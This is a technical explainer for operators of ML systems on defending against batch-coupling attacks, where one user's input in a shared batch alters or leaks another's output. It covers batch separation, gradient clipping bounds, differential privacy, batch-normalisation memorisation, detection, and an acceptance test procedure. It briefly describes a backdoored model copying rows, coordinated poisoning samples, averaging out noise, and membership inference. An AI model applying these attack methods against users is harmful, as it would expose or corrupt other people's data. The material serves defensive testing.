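An operator who finds a harmful coupling can remove the operation that mixes samples, separate users who don't trust one another, limit how much influence one sample can have, or watch for damage and undo it. These options are listed from the strongest guarantee to the weakest, and the operator should usually choose the strongest one that the system's purpose and budget allow. Some systems need several because they mix samples in more than one place.

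| Repair | What it stops | What it leaves open | When it defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the mixing operation | All influence through that operation, however many inputs the attacker sends | Other mixing operations, timing, faults in the serving software | When the system exists to learn from several people's data |
| Separate users | All same-batch influence between users, and carried influence if each user has their own stored state | An outsider's content among a user's own inputs, timing | When each user sends too little to fill a batch or adapt a model |
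| Bound each sample's influence | Large changes caused by one sample | Small changes that add up, and samples that work together | When rare but honest samples matter most |
| Detect and recover | Damage that would otherwise last | Harm done before detection, and any disclosure | When undoing an update discards too much honest data |

### Removing the operation

Batch coupling is often easy to remove when a model's parameters are fixed. Using one number scale per token, exact integer arithmetic or stored normalisation statistics can each make an operation row-local without changing the model's purpose. Someone designing a new image model can avoid batch normalisation from the start, for example by using group normalisation. A model already trained with batch normalisation usually needs retraining before it can use another kind, because its weights have adjusted to the original layer.

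Removing an operation that links inputs in a batch guarantees only that they can't affect each other through that operation. If a server gives each token its own quantization scale but still picks one set of experts for the whole batch, one input can still change the result for another. The operator therefore has to repeat the tests after each removal until the only paths left, if any, are ones they have decided to accept.

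### Separating users

In a single-tenant batch, every input belongs to the same customer. This protects customers from one another even if the model contains a hidden backdoor that copies rows, because the batch contains no other customer's rows to copy. The operator can use this repair without first finding the mixing operation.

The more a system gains from batching, the more it slows down when each customer gets a separate batch. In an invented example, one pass through a model takes 20 milliseconds, whether it processes 1 request or 32. If 32 customers each send one request, a shared batch takes 20 ms, while separate batches take 32 × 20 = 640 ms. On one chip, separating the batches cuts capacity from 1,600 requests a second to 50 and, if all the requests arrive together, raises the average wait from 20 ms to 330 ms.

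Real language-model servers can come close to the assumption behind this example. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server that produced 845 tokens a second for 10 requests and 931 for 11. Each request got about 84.5 tokens a second either way, so adding the eleventh did not slow the others.

Separating customers adds less delay when each one sends many requests at once. If the 32 requests come from four customers, separation takes four passes, or 80 ms. An operator can also separate groups instead of individuals, for example by letting one company's departments share batches. A service might offer separate batches only to customers who pay for them, as long as it tells the others that their batches are shared.

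Separate batches must keep apart the inputs of people who don't trust each other, and dividing batches by account doesn't always do this. If a mail provider classifies one customer's messages in their own batch, that batch still contains text from everyone who wrote to the customer, so one sender's message could change the result for another's.

A system that adapts must also store separate values for each customer. Suppose an adaptation method changes four numbers per channel (the mean, variance, scale and shift) in a network with 25,000 channels. At four bytes per number, one customer's state takes 400 kilobytes, and a thousand customers' states take 400 megabytes. If the method changes all of a network's 25 million parameters, a thousand copies take 100 gigabytes.

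When only the normalisation values differ between customers, the server can still process their inputs in one pass. It applies the shared weights to every input and normalises each one with the values of the customer it belongs to. This keeps most of the speed of a shared batch, but an indexing mistake could apply one customer's values to another's input, so the repaired system needs a swap test as much as the original did.

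The remaining difficulty is a lack of data. An average over n images has a typical error of 1/√n of the spread between images, which is 7% for 200 images and 32% for 10. A customer who sends ten images a day may get better results from a model that doesn't adapt.

### Bounding one sample's influence

A system that learns from many people can't remove or separate their influence completely, but it can limit each person's share. Per-sample clipping does this by shortening any gradient that exceeds a chosen length C before averaging. If gᵢ is the gradient for sample i, the update becomes

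θ ← θ − (α/m) · Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖)

Now replace one sample and keep everything else the same. One term of the sum changes, from a vector no longer than C to another vector no longer than C. The two can point in opposite directions, so they differ by at most 2C, and the parameters move by at most

2αC/m

With 100 samples, a clipping norm of 1 and a step size of 0.1, the limit is 2 × 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.002. Without clipping, there is no such limit.

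The bound applies to one step, so an attacker who has a sample in each of 500 steps can contribute up to 500 × 0.002 = 1.0 directly. The attacker also has an indirect effect, because once the parameters differ, the honest samples' gradients differ too. Clipping alone guarantees only that each later step adds at most 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 to the parameter gap. In practice the gap usually grows much more slowly, but the operator has no proof of that.

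Coordinated samples weaken the bound further. Replacing k samples can move the parameters by 0.002k in one step, or 0.04 for 20 samples. Coordination also gives attackers an advantage over honest users, whose gradients partly cancel. If 90 honest gradients of length 1 point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about √90, or 9.5. Ten malicious gradients of length 1 that point the same way have a sum of length 10, so a tenth of the batch can outweigh the rest. Honest gradients usually align somewhat, particularly early in training, which makes the attack harder than in this example.

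Clipping the batch's total gradient is a poor substitute for clipping each sample's gradient. *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning* discusses this choice for losses that compare samples. In *Differentially Private Contrastive Learning via Bounding Group-level Contribution* (2026), clipping the whole batch's gradient to length C ensures that replacing one sample changes the update by at most 2C, but it also limits the entire update to length C. A single sample might therefore reverse the update. With per-sample clipping, 100 samples that agree can produce a sum of length 100C, and replacing one still changes it by at most 2C.

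Replacing an average with a median, as in MedBN, or with a robust rule for combining client updates also limits how much a minority can change the result. All these limits restrict unusual honest contributions too, and limiting how far parameters move doesn't directly limit how far a prediction moves.

### What differential privacy adds

Clipping limits a sample's effect but can still leave a recognisable trace of it. Differential privacy adds random noise and gives a guarantee about probabilities. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, give the standard definition. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets X and X′ that differ in one record and any set of outcomes S,

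Pr[M(X) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(X′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose ε is 1, and a model trained on one dataset has a 1% chance of misdiagnosing a certain patient. Replacing one training record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, plus the very small number δ. The same inequality limits how confidently anyone can tell from the model whether a particular record was in the training data, and it holds whatever people later do with the model.

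The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each sample's gradient, sums the clipped gradients, and adds noise proportional to the clipping bound C. The privacy losses from all steps are then combined into a total. The simplest rule adds them, so ten steps with ε = 0.1 each give a total of ε = 1. More careful accounting gives a smaller total. This accounting also solves the problem of diverging parameters, because the two datasets are compared at each step from the same starting parameters.

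A group of records gets a weaker guarantee. Changing ten records one after another applies the factor e^ε ten times, so with ε = 1 and δ ignored, the limit becomes e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The guarantee would then allow a 1% chance to rise almost to certainty. If one person can submit many records, the operator has to clip and count by person instead of by record.

The loss of accuracy can be severe. Mokhtari and colleagues took a network pre-trained on public photographs and trained it to grade diabetic eye disease from about 35,000 retinal images. On a scale where 50 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 83.6 without privacy, 80.8 with ε = 8, 79.2 with ε = 3 and 69.3 with ε = 1.

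Differential privacy in training doesn't protect the new inputs that the finished model processes. If a server uses one number scale for a whole batch, someone whose input is in the same batch as a patient's new scan can still learn something about that scan, even if the model protects every scan it was trained on.

### Why batch normalisation breaks the bound

The 0.002 limit assumes that replacing one sample leaves the other 99 gradients unchanged. Batch normalisation and losses that compare samples both break this assumption. With batch normalisation, when a neighbour pushes the victim's normalised value below zero, as in the background example, the ReLU also blocks the victim's gradient through that channel. One replacement can therefore change all 100 clipped gradients, which raises the guaranteed limit from 0.002 to 0.2.

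*Considerations on the Theory of Training Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) makes this point about the 2C bound and notes that layer, group and instance normalisation avoid the problem because each uses only one sample. Group normalisation is the most common replacement in the medical studies reviewed in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025). In one of Mokhtari and colleagues' tests with ε = 3, adding group normalisation raised a small network's score on the retinal images from 57.1 to 63.7.

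Mokhtari and colleagues call it impossible to bound one image's impact under batch normalisation, which is true of the ordinary layer, but researchers have found workarounds. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) describes clipping each example's contribution to the batch mean and adding noise to the result. *On the effect of normalization layers on Differentially Private training* (2020) proposes another way to combine the layer with DP-SGD. An operator who uses such a method needs a privacy proof that covers the batch statistics as well as the gradients.

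### Batch normalisation and memorisation

*Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (Doan, Gu and Alouani, May 2026) suggests a further privacy reason to reconsider batch normalisation. The researchers trained image classifiers with and without it on data that included outliers, such as mislabelled pictures or pictures from another collection. A model can fit a randomly mislabelled picture only by memorising it. The networks with batch normalisation usually fitted more of these pictures, and did so sooner.

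The researchers then ran membership inference, an attack used to guess whether a picture was in the training data. They scored it by how well it ranked training pictures above others. When 1% of the training set came from another collection, the average score was at least 3% higher for networks with batch normalisation. When 5% did, it was at least 4% higher. On ordinary data the difference was at least 1%. The difference remained when they compared networks with similar accuracy on clean pictures.

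Their explanation concerns the layer's learned scale γ and the batch's standard deviation σ. For one outlier in a simplified network, batch normalisation multiplies the speed at which the model fits it by roughly

(γ/σ)² · (1 − (1 + t²)/B)²

where B is the batch size and t is the outlier's distance from the batch mean in standard deviations. With γ/σ = 2, B = 256 and t = 5, the model fits the outlier about 3.2 times as fast. The second factor is below 1 because an outlier also enlarges the standard deviation that divides it. The formula assumes that the outlier has little in common with the other samples and that the model already classifies those correctly.

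This result doesn't show that coupling causes the extra memorisation. Doan and colleagues found that group, instance and layer normalisation, which don't mix samples, also increased it compared with no normalisation. Replacing batch normalisation restores the clipping bound, but without clipping and noise it may not make outliers safer. Doan and colleagues propose penalising γ/σ during training. In their tests, this sharply reduced memorisation of mislabelled pictures while clean accuracy stayed close to 100%, but it offers no guarantee, and the samples remain coupled.

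### Detecting harm and recovering

Detection suits systems that can't use the stronger repairs, and it is a useful backup for those that can. Measures of this kind include resets, filters, saved versions of the model, tests on trusted examples, and logs of which inputs contributed to each update. The logs let an operator return to a version saved before an attack and repeat the later updates without the suspect inputs. Otherwise, going back also discards everything honest users have contributed since.

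The longer an attack goes undetected, the more people it can harm. If a service makes 5,000 predictions an hour and checks its model once an hour, an attack just after a check can affect almost 5,000 predictions before the next one. An attack that affects only inputs in the same batch may end before any monitor reacts. An attack that discloses a victim's data is worse, because the victim's answer can still be correct and the operator can't take back what the attacker has read.

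### Why batch-invariant kernels are a different repair

Batch-invariant kernels keep the order of each sum the same, which stops answers from varying with batch size. They don't control which numbers go into the sum, so they don't isolate customers from one another.

Installing batch-invariant kernels when the goal is isolation can be a mistake, because they reduce throughput. In their January 2026 experiment with 11 requests, Gond and colleagues switched on SGLang's deterministic mode because one request needed repeatable output. The whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and throughput fell by 56%, from 931 tokens a second to about 415. In tests where every request was available at the start, it fell by 24% to 36%. Much of the slowdown comes from matrix multiplication, since a kernel with one fixed order can't split its sums differently to suit small batches. The batch-invariant kernel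 they measured reached 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for the standard one.

An alternative, LLM-42, lets the model generate several tokens with the fast kernels and then replays them in a pass of fixed size, which always adds numbers in the same order. If the replay produces the same tokens, the server releases them. If not, the server keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, uses the replay's token there, and generates the rest again. The server also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the replay, so that small differences don't carry forward.

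When one request in 11 needed deterministic output, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens a second, within 3% of the fast mode. Even when every request needed it, the server regenerated at most 11% of tokens in the tests where all requests were available at the start. In the prototype, each replay briefly stalls every running request, and requests can't share cached text.

LLM-42 doesn't provide isolation either. Gond and colleagues reason that a token's result varies because of the order of its own sums, not because of other tokens' values. That holds only if the model's operations are row-local. LLM-42's replay processes several requests together, so a shared number scale would let one request affect another during the replay too.

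The 56% fall is also a loss of service, since one customer's request slowed down ten others. A provider that lets customers ask for determinism should check how much they can delay each other.

### Random grouping and added noise

Random grouping makes it harder for an attacker to share a batch with a chosen victim, but it doesn't change what the model computes when their inputs do share one. Küchler and colleagues point out that attackers who will accept any victim remain a significant threat. An attacker with a particular target can wait for a shared batch. If the chance of sharing a batch with each of the victim's requests is 2%, the chance of sharing at least one in 100 requests is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. Random grouping is therefore most useful against attacks that need many places in the same batch, or many encounters with the same secret.

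Adding noise has a similar weakness, because an attacker can average it out over repeated measurements. If a neighbour's text shifts a log probability by 0.01 and the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, an attacker learns almost nothing from one measurement. But an attacker who can repeat it 400 times under the same conditions reduces the noise in the average to 0.1/√400 = 0.005, half the size of the shift. Rounding the output may not help much, since Xie and colleagues' test identified neighbouring texts from log probabilities rounded to two decimal places.

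Differential privacy also uses noise, but it scales the noise to a proven limit on one person's effect and counts every release against a total privacy budget. Noise that an operator sets by guesswork has no such basis, and it makes every honest customer's answer slightly worse.

### An acceptance procedure

Before putting a repaired system into service, the operator should be able to complete the following steps.

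1. **Write down the claim.** It should name who is isolated from whom and say whether timing and text length count. If the repair only limits influence, it should give the limit and the number of samples an attacker may control.

2. **List every deployed configuration.** This includes the model file, number format, batch sizes, text lengths, kernels, chips and adaptation settings. A test version with different kernels doesn't count.

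3. **Run the static check on each model variant.** Two formats, three batch sizes and four text lengths make 24 variants. At Küchler and colleagues' upper figure of 30 minutes per check, that takes no more than 12 hours. A variant that the checker can't analyse hasn't passed.

4. **Run the swap test on each configuration.** The operator should also run it on a version that mixes samples on purpose, such as one with a shared number scale. If the test misses that coupling, its silence about the repaired system means little. For a claim of isolation, one confirmed change is a failure.

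5. **Test any bound directly.** The operator can run one training step twice from the same saved parameters, replacing a single sample with one that has an enormous gradient. With the settings used earlier and the privacy noise turned off, the two results should differ by no more than 0.002, apart from rounding.

6. **Measure accuracy and throughput.** Accuracy should include rare groups of users, whom clipping and filters can hurt without much effect on the average. Speed tests should cover heavy traffic. At 12 requests a second, SGLang's deterministic mode raised Gond and colleagues' median response time from 2.15 to 4.64 seconds. At 18 a second, it raised it from 2.84 to 10.6.

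7. **Attack the repair with full knowledge of it.** The tester should get the largest share of a batch that an outsider could really obtain, and design the attack around the defence. Against clipping, that means many small contributions in the same direction. Against separate batches, it means looking for stored values that customers still share. MedBN did well against an older attack and much worse against a later one, so a defence that has faced only old attacks hasn't earned much trust.

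8. **Repeat the procedure after every change of kernel, quantisation or batching.** An update to a serving program can change a default number scale, and a new chip can lead the software to choose a different multiplication method, even though the model file stays the same. The operator can automate the static check and swap test so that a release stops when either fails, and repeat the attack whenever the change affects the repair or researchers publish a stronger one.
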